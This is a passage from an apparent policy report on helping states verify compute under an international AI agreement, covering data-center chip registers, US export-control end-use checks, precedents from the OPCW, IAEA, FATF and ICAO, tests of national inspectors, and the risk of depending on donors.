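The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, which encourages members to develop skills, infrastructure and national rules. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance the same year and has since backed plans for an AI safety network. Latin American governments have issued joint declarations on AI ethics, beginning in Santiago in 2023. In the Gulf, most expertise is in national bodies such as Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority. These initiatives could help officials meet and agree on terms, but none is known to employ inspectors or to have the power to demand a data center's records.

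The European Union is the exception, because its AI Office has technical staff and can require developers of general-purpose models to hand over information. But these powers rest on decades of shared EU law, and they apply to models more than to the data centers where companies train them.

ASEAN is the most promising place to start. Its members Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand all host data centers, so they could share the cost, and they have a common interest in tracking computing work that moves between Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia. They could begin with a joint course and a common form for reporting large customers. The form would require some trust, but much less than letting Indonesian officials inspect a Malaysian data center.

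In some regions, a purely regional group might have too few members to be useful. Brazil is the only Latin American country with a confirmed project close to the size of the largest sites, so a group there could have only one member for some time. Brazil might do better to share specialists with the UAE or Malaysia. This would mean more travel and less convenient time zones, but distant partners have fewer reasons to spy on each other's data centers.

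## From no regulator to a first inspection: sequencing the help

Courses, model laws and shared specialists take time to arrange, and a large data center may be running before any of them is in place. A host state with no regulator could reach a first joint inspection in about 16 months if it used temporary powers and let outsiders do some of the work. The United States already checks how companies abroad use its chips, but it has few officers for the job, and the host government may learn little from their visits. Suppliers could also hold back new chips until the host is ready, which would be reasonable if the wait were short and the same rule applied to rich countries.

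### Data centers go up faster than laws

The United States and the UAE signed a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. Epoch AI expected Stargate UAE to reach its first 200 MW in December 2026, only 19 months later. In Malaysia, DayOne's Nusajaya campus grew from about 50 MW to 473 MW in 22 months.

Laws that implement treaties can take far longer. The Philippines took 28 years to pass its chemical weapons law, and Kenya had reported none in the same period. These are slow cases, but nearly a third of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members still lack a complete law. An AI law might pass sooner because more money depends on it, but it would have to pass about fourteen times faster than the Philippine law to be ready within two years.

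A host state doesn't need a full act to begin checking, though. It could start under an existing statute, as Malaysia did with its 2025 permit rule, while its parliament works on the permanent law.

### Eight stages

| Stage | Test for passing it | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The ministry that approves data centers signs the request and names an official who answers letters. | 1 |
| Needs assessment | The government endorses a plan with a date and a responsible person for each task. | 4 |
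| Temporary legal basis | An operator has handed over records that it could previously have withheld. | 2 |
| Appointment of an office | At least two officials work there full time, with money for two years. | 2 |
| First register | Officials have registered or ruled out every large electricity customer, and a random sample of chips matches the list. | 4 |
| First declaration | The office can explain any large difference from chip exporters' records within 30 days. | 1 |
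| Joint inspection | The host's officials lead the visit, get in on the day they choose and find nearly all the discrepancies that the inspectors find. | 2 |
| Independent operation | The office completes a year of visits, outsiders' spot checks agree with its results, and the permanent law is in force. | 12 |

The months are estimates for a country with a few large sites. The second stage has the best precedent. In the second round of COMPASS, the IAEA's program for national nuclear accounting, assessments began in January 2024. The IAEA finished those for Cameroon and Ghana by July and agreed on work plans with the governments by the end of August. Bangladesh didn't need a new assessment because it had one in 2022. A country that expects to attract data centers could ask for its assessment early, which would save several months later on.

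The IAEA also has a longer-running system of plans for nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. A state asks for a plan, writes it with the agency and reviews it about every three years. Diplomacy and Commerce's *15 Years of the Integrated Nuclear Security Support Plan* reports that 112 countries used the system in its first 15 years and 92 of them endorsed a plan. Up to 80% of requests for nuclear security help came through the system, which helps donors avoid paying for the same course twice. An AI inspectorate could also use a single plan for each state, but would need to review it every six months or so because data centers grow quickly.

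The temporary legal basis can be modest. A government might refuse to connect a new site to the grid until the owner supplies a chip inventory. Sites that already have power are harder to cover, and the government may have to interpret an older statute broadly or persuade operators to sign an agreement. These powers probably won't support a criminal case over an illegal training run. They also take some pressure off parliament to pass a permanent law, so the last test requires one. A state whose bill stalled would stay at the seventh stage, with foreign inspectors still doing part of its work, which might prompt its ministers to revive the bill.

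Before the joint inspection, officials would benefit from a rehearsal like the one COMPASS held in Bangladesh. States should also be able to return to an earlier stage. If a site doubles in size and the register doesn't change, the state no longer meets the test for the fifth stage, even if it passed the year before.

### Who does the work in the meantime

| Who does the work | Who sees the data | Who can be refused entry | What the host state learns |
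|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, under an agreement with the host | The inspectorate, and the host if the agreement gives it copies | Individual inspectors, but not the whole inspectorate | A good deal, if its officials join every visit |
| Experts from a partner state | The host's office and probably the partner's government | Any of the experts, since they are guests | The most, if they work beside local staff |
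| Data center operator, under contract | The operator, and the host for whatever the contract covers | The host's own officials, unless law or contract lets them in | How to read a report, but not how to check one |
| Chip-supplying government, through export conditions | That government and the companies involved | The supplier's officers, though a refusal may cost the site future chips | Little, unless it negotiates a share of the findings |

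The inspectorate is the most natural choice for examining usage logs, because it would employ the specialists and answer to all the parties. It should use separate teams to help a state write its declaration and to check it, because using the same people for both would create a conflict of interest.

Partner states can supply more people. COMPASS had 18 partner countries and the European Commission to draw on in its second round. A host worried about espionage could ask for experts from two governments that distrust each other, since each would watch what the other copied. This might also make the results more credible abroad, but it would slow the work down.

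The operator can start soonest, because it already has an inventory and knows the building. It also has the strongest reason to hide a violation. A government could reasonably let an operator compile the chip list and send in meter readings, as long as someone else picks the sample and checks it. It shouldn't let the operator decide whether a customer's training run was legal.

The mix of help should change as the host gains experience. The operator could supply the first list, a partner's experts could check it with two or three local officials, and the inspectorate could handle the logs. Each agreement should have an end date, although a date alone won't end the host's need for outside help.

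### American conditions on chips abroad

The fourth arrangement already exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips companies may export and on what terms. Its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them.

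Another part of the rule covers remote customers and applies worldwide. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Linked data centers count as one, so a customer couldn't avoid the rule by dividing its work between connected sites in Johor and Batam.

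The threshold is low enough to be useful for an AI agreement. Around 1,700 H100s could reach the strictest of the proposed treaty limits in three months, so data centers that follow the American rule would have to identify Chinese customers well before they reached that size. Data centers already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Malaysia could fill much of its first customer register by requiring operators to give it a copy of whatever they prepare for Washington. The register would still lack customers from countries that the United States trusts.

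In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for selling certain chips to China. The buyer has to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The license applicant also has to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. A host state could ask for a similar list without designing a new form.

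Some conditions apply to governments. Under a 2024 program to preapprove data centers, the host government had to give the United States assurances about the safe use of the chips, and US officials considered whether the applicant would accept American inspections (Export Compliance Daily (2024)). Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. The rule's summary gives no steps for getting off the list of five, so a government that wants to improve has to guess what would be enough.

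US treatment of the UAE suggests that a host's ability to verify may not be what matters most in decisions about chip access. In July 2026 BIS let the Emirati government and approved companies receive AI chips without a license. It cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, but also its military partnership with the United States and its promise to invest in American data centers. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the change gave G42 license-free access despite reported concerns about technology reaching China. Whoever is right, other parties to an AI agreement shouldn't treat the decision as evidence that Emirati officials can count chips.

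### End-use checks

BIS enforces its conditions partly through end-use checks, which are visits to foreign companies that have received, or are due to receive, American products. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. An analyst in the United States uses trade and intelligence records to pick a risky shipment. BIS notifies the foreign government or company, and an export control officer arranges the visit with the embassy and local authorities. The officer looks for the goods, asks how the company is using them and recommends a rating of favorable, unfavorable or unverified.

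"Unverified" means that the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused access or the officer couldn't find the company. Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus that the audit covered in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 94 (14%) ended this way. The company is then supposed to go on a watch list, which makes future exports to it harder. A host state or a data center can therefore keep an American officer out, but the company risks being listed. The procedure doesn't include giving the findings to the host government.

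The number of officers is small, and sources disagree about it. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put it at 12 in June 2025, and a member of Congress said 11 at a hearing in February 2026, according to Lokmat Times. By July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, counted 25 enforcement officials overseas in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) and asked Congress to pay for 65. BIS has been hiring, but the figure of 25 may also include other kinds of staff. Kessler told Congress that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* found a single officer responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

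According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. Export control officers did about 88% of the checks. If there were 12 officers, each averaged about 135 checks, or nearly three a week.

That pace may be fine for checking whether a machine tool is in the right factory, but a thorough inspection of a large data center might take three people two weeks. At that rate, 12 officers could do about 84 inspections a year if they did nothing else. Inspecting Malaysia's 55 operating data centers twice a year would require 110 inspections. Even 65 officers could do only about 455 a year worldwide, and they also have to check aircraft parts, chemicals and everything else that BIS controls.

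BIS has also struggled to keep track of the checks it orders. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. Officers had never carried out 23 of these checks, and managers didn't know until the auditors told them. The 642 checks covered about one export in 15,000. Most exports were presumably harmless, so sensitive goods may have received more attention than the ratio suggests.

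An officer can confirm that every chip is in its rack without learning who is using the chips. The rule on remote customers relies mainly on companies to vet their own customers, and a visit can test that vetting only if the officer also reads contracts and logs. Host states could get more from the visits by asking to send an official along each time. The official would see how an experienced inspector works, and the American officer might gain access to the site more easily.

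### Should new data centers wait for the host?

Chip suppliers or the parties to an AI agreement could withhold new capacity until the host state reached a minimum stage, such as completing its first register. The best reason to do so is that it would give developers a reason to push for the law. Chemical weapons bills often have no one pushing for them, but a developer that couldn't switch on a $3 billion data center until officials could inspect it would press the minister regularly. Chips are also much easier to count as they arrive than to find later.

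Events in November 2026 suggest that governments respond quickly to pressure on the chip supply. BIS released its rule on November 16, and by November 18 Malaysia was telling data centers to comply, CNA reported. Singapore was discussing the details with American officials and said it didn't condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). But telling companies to obey American rules does not create an inspection system. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) presents the restrictions as a chance to toughen local oversight, though it is too early to know whether governments will take it.

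The main objection to a wait is that it would put poorer states at an unfair disadvantage. The UAE can hire consultants and pass the tests quickly, but Kenya or Nigeria might lose a project because its government employed too few engineers, while the United States carried on building. If a finished $3 billion site stood idle and its capital cost 8% a year, each month of delay would cost about $20 million. An investor who expected a year's delay would probably build elsewhere.

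Whoever judged the host's readiness could also cause delays. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025. Early that year it stopped processing licenses for months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A short-staffed inspectorate could leave a well-prepared state waiting just as long.

Worldwide conditions are also hard to sustain politically. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licenses. Morrison Foerster recounts that companies and American allies protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Any new version would need China's agreement, because a host refused American chips could otherwise try to buy Chinese ones.

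These objections rule out a general freeze on construction, but perhaps not a narrower condition. Owners could build whenever they liked, but no site or expansion above 5 MW could switch on its AI chips until the host state had registered them and was able to send someone to count them. The same rule would apply in Texas and Inner Mongolia. Any state that asked for help would be entitled to it within 90 days. If the inspectorate missed that deadline, the site could open using the operator's own inventory, subject to a later check.

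A poor state would then lose time only if it refused help or didn't ask. By the estimates above, getting from a request to a first register takes about 13 months. A government that asked for help when builders broke ground on a 19-month project would have its register six months before the project was finished.

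## Measuring whether assistance has worked: laws on paper and enforcement

If assistance works, officials in the recipient state should start catching problems they would once have missed. Hardly anyone measures this. The OPCW counts the laws its members have passed, relying mostly on their own reports, and by that count progress has been slow since 2013. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, also rates how well countries apply their laws, and most score badly. An AI inspectorate could go further by planting errors and checking whether national authorities find them.

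### Events, laws, powers and violations

Events are the easiest thing to count. The OPCW reports that its chemical safety and security program held 37 courses and other events in 2025 for over 700 participants. These figures are probably accurate, but they don't measure whether any warehouse became safer.

A new law is better evidence that assistance has worked, because ministers and members of parliament had to act. It is better still if officials use their powers, for example by demanding records, refusing a license or fining a company that reports late. The purpose of all this is to find or deter violations.

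A state can do well on the first two counts and badly on the others. For example, it might send ten officials abroad for training and pass an excellent act but never write to a data center.

Violation counts, where they exist, are hard to interpret. A state that reports no violations may have honest companies or inattentive inspectors. If fines double, officials may be getting better at their jobs, or companies may be cheating more. The counts also can't show how many violations were deterred.

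### The OPCW's count of laws

| States reporting | 2013 | 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law covering all seven initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| A law covering some of them | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| No law | 47 | 29 | 27 |
| Full powers of access for inspectors | 95 | 114 | 118 |
| Full protection of confidential information | 94 | 126 | 127 |
| Full rules for initial declarations by industry | 177 | 160 | 159 |

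By March 2026 the first three figures were 131, 36 and 26. The Convention gained a few members over the period, so shares are a fairer comparison than totals. The share of members with complete laws rose from 57% in 2013 to 67% in July 2025, and the share with full access powers rose from 50% to 61%. This is real progress, but nearly four in ten members, including some with no plants to inspect, still hadn't reported a full legal basis for letting inspectors in.

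The last row of the table should make readers cautious about the others. Only 142 states had reported any implementing law in 2013, so the 177 listed for that year can't all have had a law on declarations. That figure may include every state that had sent in a declaration, with or without a law behind it, so the apparent drop of 18 states by 2025 may not mean that any state lost its rules. The 2025 figure is also puzzling, because OPCW lists 159 states with full rules for initial declarations but only 126 with any of the additional measures for industry, a category that seems to include those rules.

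### How the OPCW gets its figures

Each year the Secretariat asks every member to fill in a form listing the measures it has adopted. In 2025 it received 136 replies, the second-highest number since the current criteria took effect. If a government doesn't reply, the Secretariat generally leaves that government's rating unchanged.

Only 53 states replied in 2014, and the same number in 2015. Some of the improvement since then may therefore reflect better reporting of laws that already existed. Samoa, for example, moved from a partial to a complete rating in the 2025 figures, which the OPCW partly credits to better communication with Pacific governments. The change could reflect new legislation or a fuller account of existing laws.

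Only nine of the 27 states without a law replied. But the OPCW's country list gives 2025 as the date of the last update for 16 of the 27, so the Secretariat must have heard from several of the states that didn't reply in some other way.

Some of the ratings are based on old information. Kiribati and Niue last updated their information in 2010, the Comoros in 2011 and Lesotho in 2012, and the OPCW rates all four as complete. Members only agreed the rating criteria in 2013, so the Secretariat must have applied them to the older information. The laws are probably still in force, because parliaments rarely repeal this kind of act. It is harder to know whether anyone still works in the offices the laws created.

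An AI inspectorate could let ratings expire. If the OPCW changed a rating to "unknown" whenever a state had sent no update since 2022, its July 2025 count of complete laws would fall from 130 to 115. A short expiry date would matter more for AI than for chemical weapons, because a description of a country's data centers from 2012 would be useless today.

The OPCW has some ways to check what governments tell it. It holds the text of at least some measures from 159 states, so its lawyers can confirm that a law exists and read what it covers. Its online form, which 40% of the states that replied in 2025 used, makes it easier to spot an answer that contradicts last year's. Reporting errors can also make a state look worse than it is. Several governments admitted that they had no full overview of their own laws, partly because ministries didn't tell the national authority about changes.

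### Do states use their laws?

The OPCW's 2025 overview shows that 150 states have full criminal penalties for breaking the Convention's main bans. It doesn't count how many have charged anyone, refused a license or made a company correct a declaration.

There is often an innocent explanation for a law that nobody uses. Niue has fewer than 2,000 people, so the lack of chemical weapons trials is no reason to doubt its police. An unused law on AI would be harder to excuse in a country with large data centers, because late reports and wrong serial numbers are so common that a working authority should have dealt with some within its first year.

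Counting prosecutions can mislead in the other direction. American prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread toxic chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of her husband's lover. The victim's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law didn't cover such a local crime. For several years before that, a count of prosecutions or convictions would have included the case as an enforcement success.

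The best-documented attempt to correct a declaration involved Syria. The Secretariat spent more than 11 years questioning Syria's account of its chemical weapons and repeatedly reported that the account was neither accurate nor complete. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors visit more than 20 locations, interview former weapons experts and collect over 6,000 documents.

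In January 2026 an OPCW team went to a site near Aleppo to look at 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. Officials from the Syrian national authority accompanying the team said the cylinders were gone and they didn't know where they were. The next day, the authorities said someone had removed the cylinders on December 24 and reportedly destroyed them at a local scrapyard. The authorities had opened an investigation.

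Syria added facilities, materials and munitions to its declaration on June 15, 2026, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. But the group judged that Syria had not fully met the conditions for recovering its suspended rights in the OPCW, and pointed to 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat raised.

Syria is an extreme case, since few states have just replaced a government that used chemical weapons, but an AI inspectorate should expect failures like the missing cylinders too. The new government had invited the inspectors, yet its own national authority had lost track of the most important objects at the site. Nobody could have foreseen this from the OPCW's table, which lists Syria as having a draft law and last updated its entry in 2020.

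### Separate ratings for law and performance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations set out the laws and institutions that countries need. Assessors give each country two sets of ratings. "Technical compliance" covers whether the laws and institutions exist, and "effectiveness" covers whether they achieve 11 listed results, such as stopping criminals from hiding behind shell companies.

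Countries' ratings are much higher for their laws than for how effectively they apply them. FATF (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that only 10% supervised banks and other businesses effectively. On company ownership, 52% had adequate rules and 9% applied them effectively. On how well private firms prevented money laundering, 97% of the 120 countries assessed received one of the two lowest grades. FATF concluded that many governments were passing laws just to meet a formal requirement.

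The comparison is somewhat unfair to these governments. FATF updated the legal ratings when a country improved its laws after the assessment, but it took the effectiveness ratings from the original assessment, which could be several years old. A country that passed a good law in 2018 and learned to use it by 2021 might get credit only for the law. FATF says that low effectiveness often means a government has not had time to put its policies into practice. Even so, the difference in dates is unlikely to explain most of a gap as large as the one between 52% and 9%.

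The results also depend heavily on which countries FATF rates. More than 80% of its own members, which mostly have large economies, understood their money-laundering risks well and responded to them, compared with 19% of countries that belong only to its regional partner bodies. Rich countries may have better financial police, but they also have more staff to prepare evidence for the assessors, and a visiting team can't easily tell which of these explains a high rating.

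The ownership figures matter for AI verification because a host state that wants to know who controls a data center company will usually start with its own company register. If FATF is right that fewer than one country in ten can reliably find out who controls a company, a chip register could contain accurate serial numbers for thousands of chips but list mostly shell companies as their owners.

FATF publishes each country's ratings for its laws and for how well they work in practice together in *Consolidated assessment ratings*, so a government can't easily advertise the better set and keep quiet about the other. An AI inspectorate should do the same. FATF's current round of assessments puts more weight on results and leaves less time between visits, which would suit AI even better.

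### Aviation audits and pandemic scores

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines and airports. Its auditors ask several hundred standard questions in eight areas, from basic legislation to inspections and fixing safety problems. A state's score is the share of questions with a satisfactory answer. The worldwide average has been a little under 70% in recent years. Because the score combines laws with practice, a state can do respectably overall while being weak at inspection, so the breakdown by area is more useful.

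ICAO also flags serious safety problems, which probably has more effect than the score. In 2015 it flagged Thailand's certification of airlines, and Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the flag in October 2017. Unlike the five countries on the American list for chip licenses, Thailand knew what it had to fix and who would decide when it had done so.

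COVID-19 tested the scores that countries had received for pandemic preparedness. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University, ranked the United States first out of 195 countries, with a score of 83.5 out of 100. New Zealand came 35th with 54. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19, while New Zealand kept the virus out for most of the first two years and had one of the lowest death rates among rich countries.

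Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, and researchers disagree about the wider evidence. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and found that preparedness scores didn't explain infection rates, while trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) replied that countries with old populations and accurate death statistics look worse than they should. After adjusting for both, they found that higher preparedness scores were associated with fewer deaths.

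The index may have measured laboratories and plans reasonably well, but it was much worse at predicting what political leaders would do with them. An AI authority could have the same problem if its inspectors can find a forbidden training run but its minister doesn't want them to.

### Form without function

The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock explain gaps like the ones FATF found as "isomorphic mimicry", which means copying the appearance of a successful institution without its abilities. They compare it to a harmless snake that has evolved the colored bands of a venomous one and so keeps predators away without venom.

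In their account, donors want results they can see within a few years, and a new law or office is easy to see. Governments learn that new laws and offices bring money and approval. Since nobody checks whether the office does its job, its staff gain little by improving, and a reformer who does things differently risks losing that approval. The office can stay this way for decades while everyone involved reports success.

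They also warn against giving a new institution too much to do too early. An office that can't yet count chips at one site probably won't manage to police every data center in the country, and its staff may start faking the paperwork to keep up. They propose instead starting with a problem that local officials want to solve, trying something small, seeing whether it works and adjusting. For a host state, that might mean counting the chips in one building properly before writing procedures for every building.

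The OPCW could reply that law has to come first. Without a law, an inspector who is refused entry has no way to insist, and a prosecutor has no offence to charge. A law can also become useful much later than its drafters expected. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act was 15 years old when officials used it for AI chips, so donors would have been wrong to dismiss it as a formality in 2012.

I think the two sides mostly disagree about what should happen after the law passes.

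In its first year, a new authority that will eventually work well can look the same as one that never will, since both have a law, an office and few results. Assessors need two or three tests over several years to tell them apart, because the first kind of authority should improve over that time.

### Tests for an AI authority

An AI inspectorate could test national authorities much as the OPCW tests its laboratories, by giving them problems whose answers it already knows.

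| Test | What the tester does | What a good authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | With an operator's help, puts 50 invented serial numbers into its chip list | Finds the problem and questions the operator within 30 days |
| Unannounced count | Names a site in the morning | Reaches the racks within 24 hours, and its count matches a second team's |
| Missing shipment | Withholds one delivery of chips from the import records but leaves it in the exporter's | Notices the difference and traces the chips |
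| Split customer | Has a volunteer company divide a large job between two cloud providers | Adds the two parts together |
| Absent expert | Repeats an earlier test while the cluster specialist is on leave | Does nearly as well as before |

Filing a false chip list would normally be a crime, so the law must exempt operators who do it for a test. Before the test starts, the inspectorate should give a sealed description of the planted error to two governments that distrust each other. Otherwise, an operator whose chips were really missing could claim that their absence was part of a test.

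One success doesn't prove much. If an authority finds all n planted errors, the lowest detection rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is:

Minimum detection rate = 0.05^(1/n)

Finding ten out of ten errors shows a detection rate of at least 74%. To show 90%, the authority would have to find 29 out of 29. These figures are valid only if the errors are independent, so the errors need to be of different kinds. If all 29 were forged labels, an inspector who can't recognize a forged label would miss every one.

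The tester should include clean records as well as planted errors, because otherwise an authority could get a perfect score by flagging every record. Suppose officials review 200 customer reports, four of which hide a serious violation. If they caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 5% of honest reports, they would catch about four guilty customers but accuse about ten innocent ones, and ministers would soon stop listening to the officials.

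Officials will learn to pass whatever tests they expect. If a tester always plants serial numbers, inspectors will become good at finding them, so the inspectorate should change the tests every year and keep some secret. Surprise visits are also hard to keep secret in a small country, where the person who books the car may be related to someone who works at the data center.

None of these exercises tests whether a government will act against a company it wants to keep. The inspectorate could partly test this by choosing the site that matters most to the ministry, such as one partly owned by a state fund, and by following real cases after the exercise. If the authority has found twelve late reports but fined only the three smallest companies, the problem is probably reluctance to penalize the larger ones rather than the inspectors' ability.

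Publishing the results would put pressure on governments, as ICAO's warning did on Thailand, but it would also show smugglers which country to use. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a grade for each area after six months and keep the details confidential. The delay would give the state time to fix the worst gaps.

### Did the help make the difference?

A good test result doesn't prove that assistance caused it. The authority may have hired two excellent engineers, or a frightened operator may have started keeping better records. Donors sometimes evaluate their own programs, as Canada has done, but most assistance starts without anyone measuring how well the recipient was already doing, and nobody can reconstruct that baseline later.

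An AI inspectorate could run the planted-error test before the first adviser arrives. It will probably have too few trainers to help every host at once, so it could also test the states that are waiting. Suppose four states receive help in the first year and four in the second. If the first group improves from finding three errors in ten to finding eight during the first year, while the second group improves from three to four, the help very likely improved detection. Eight states are too few for a precise estimate. Drawing lots for places in the first group would make the comparison fairer, though the inspectorate might reasonably refuse to do so if one of the eight had a far larger data center than the rest.

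The most informative test is how well the office performs a year after the advisers have left. If it found eight out of ten errors with foreign experts present and finds three out of ten without them, it was relying on the experts to find the errors.

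## Money, control and dependence on donors

An authority may depend on foreign experts to detect cheating, and on donors to pay its salaries, supply its software or decide which companies it checks. This dependence is a bigger problem for verification than for most aid, because a donor's own companies may run the data centers under inspection. Current assistance with the chemical and nuclear treaties relies partly on voluntary contributions, which can stop at short notice. A fee on data centers could replace most donor money, but the authority would then depend on the industry it checks.

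### Four kinds of dependence

| Dependence on | How to recognize it | How it could bias verification |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The office would lay off staff within months if one donor stopped paying. | Officials go easy on companies from the donor's country. |
| Foreign experts | Nobody local can tell when an expert is wrong. | An expert overlooks a problem or passes secrets home. |
| Donor-owned tools and data | The office would lose its register or its software if the donor cut off access. | The donor can read the records, and local officials can't check the software's results. |
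| Donors' priorities | The work plan changes whenever the donors' interests do. | The office checks the donor's rivals closely and other companies hardly at all. |

Suppose a donor pays $1 million of an authority's $1.5 million budget, and a company from the donor's country runs the largest data center. Inspectors find 300 fewer chips there than the company declared. Even without pressure from the donor, the head of the authority may accept the company's first explanation and not order another visit, for fear of losing the funding. This could happen at Stargate UAE, which two American companies are to operate, if the United States also financed the Emirati authority.

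Even if the head of the authority behaves perfectly, other parties to the agreement can't be sure of that, and they may discount every clean report from a site whose operator comes from the donor's country. An AI agreement could forbid donors to pay for or staff inspections of data centers that their own companies own or operate, and leave those inspections to the inspectorate. Extending the ban to data centers that only use chips from the donor's companies would go too far, since it would exclude the United States from almost every site with Nvidia chips.

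A donor that keeps the chip register on its own servers can read the name of every customer. Donated tools can also be biased in ways that are hard to notice. For example, a closed program that estimates the number of chips from power readings may assume the wrong type of chip, and officials who can't see that assumption will unknowingly repeat the error.

A donor's priorities can distort the overall picture even if every finding is accurate. If a donor pays only for a search for Chinese customers, the search may produce an excellent list of them, but it would miss an American developer conducting a forbidden training run in the same building.

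A state that no longer depends on foreign experts can still depend on foreign money. The emergency courses in Jinja, Uganda, for example, have local teachers but still rely on British money.

### Who pays for help today

The OPCW gets nearly all its regular income from its members' compulsory dues, which supply €80.0 million of its €82.9 million budget for 2026 (OPCW, 2025). Each member's share follows the United Nations scale, adjusted for differences in membership (OPCW, 2025, in a separate decision), so richer countries pay much more. The UN scale for 2025 to 2027 assigns 22% to the United States and about 20% to China. An AI inspectorate that copied it would get about two-fifths of its dues from the two countries it would most need to check.

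The OPCW funds its Programme for Africa from its regular budget and from donations. It names Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and the European Union as recent supporters. In mid-2024 its Secretariat published ten project proposals for donors to consider, which gives donors a say in which projects go ahead. France, for example, paid for an investigation course for French-speaking police. A country may wait longer for help if no donor is interested in its language or problems.

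Voluntary contributions vary widely in size. In October 2025 the Czech Republic donated just over €10,000 to the OPCW's Programme for Africa, according to fundsforNGOs' *Czech Republic Donates Over €10,000 to Strengthen OPCW Programs in Africa* (2025). Denmark gave the OPCW more than €800,000 in November 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that a fund to help Ukraine protect itself against chemical weapons had received €8.2 million by March 2026. Ukraine is at war, so donors had good reason to give it more. But the Secretariat can't simply use the fund's unspent €4.8 million to train customs officers in Benin.

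Voluntary contributions also pay for some of the OPCW's most important work. The Director-General calls Syria its most complex and resource-intensive task, yet the members decided that these contributions should remain the main source of money for the mission there, "insofar as sustainable". They added only €438,498 from an earlier budget surplus.

The IAEA's COMPASS program still depends on donations, although it became part of the agency's regular training in 2024. The IAEA lists nine countries that gave money for the second round: Australia, Belgium, France, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Sweden, the UAE, Britain and the United States. The UAE's donation suggests that a state hosting AI may need expertise much more than money.

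### Do repeated extensions show dependence?

The OPCW has repeatedly extended its Programme for Africa, and its governing council noted the plan for another phase in March 2026 (OPCW, *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council*, 2026). A skeptic could reasonably ask why African states still need help after so many courses.

A continuing need for training does not necessarily show that a state's staff are incompetent or dependent, since professional inspectors also keep training. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW held 30 courses, totalling 1,039 days of training, for its own industry inspectors and other staff who carry out industry inspections. African members also pay dues to the OPCW, so they help fund the training they receive.

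What changes between phases matters more than the number of extensions. A program is reducing dependence if local people take over the teaching or the cost, but probably isn't if outsiders give the same advice to the same governments in every phase. By this test, the Programme for Africa has done well in emergency training, where African instructors now teach others, and much less well in legislation. An AI inspectorate should report after each phase how much of the work and the cost the host state has taken over.

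### Canada's evaluation

Canada's Weapons Threat Reduction Program spent more than C$528 million over six years on reducing threats from nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons, including C$62 million through the IAEA and C$19 million through the OPCW. The consulting firm Goss Gilroy assessed what the spending achieved in Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Weapons Threat Reduction Program (WTRP), 2018-19 to 2023-24* (2025).

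The evaluators chose up to ten projects in each of four areas, read the project files and held 84 interviews about them. They held another 19 interviews about the program as a whole, reviewed more than 70 publications and 12 international datasets, and visited Europe and Southeast Asia. But they interviewed the intended beneficiaries of only a few projects. Many of the other interviewees worked for organizations that Canada funds, which gave them a reason to be positive.

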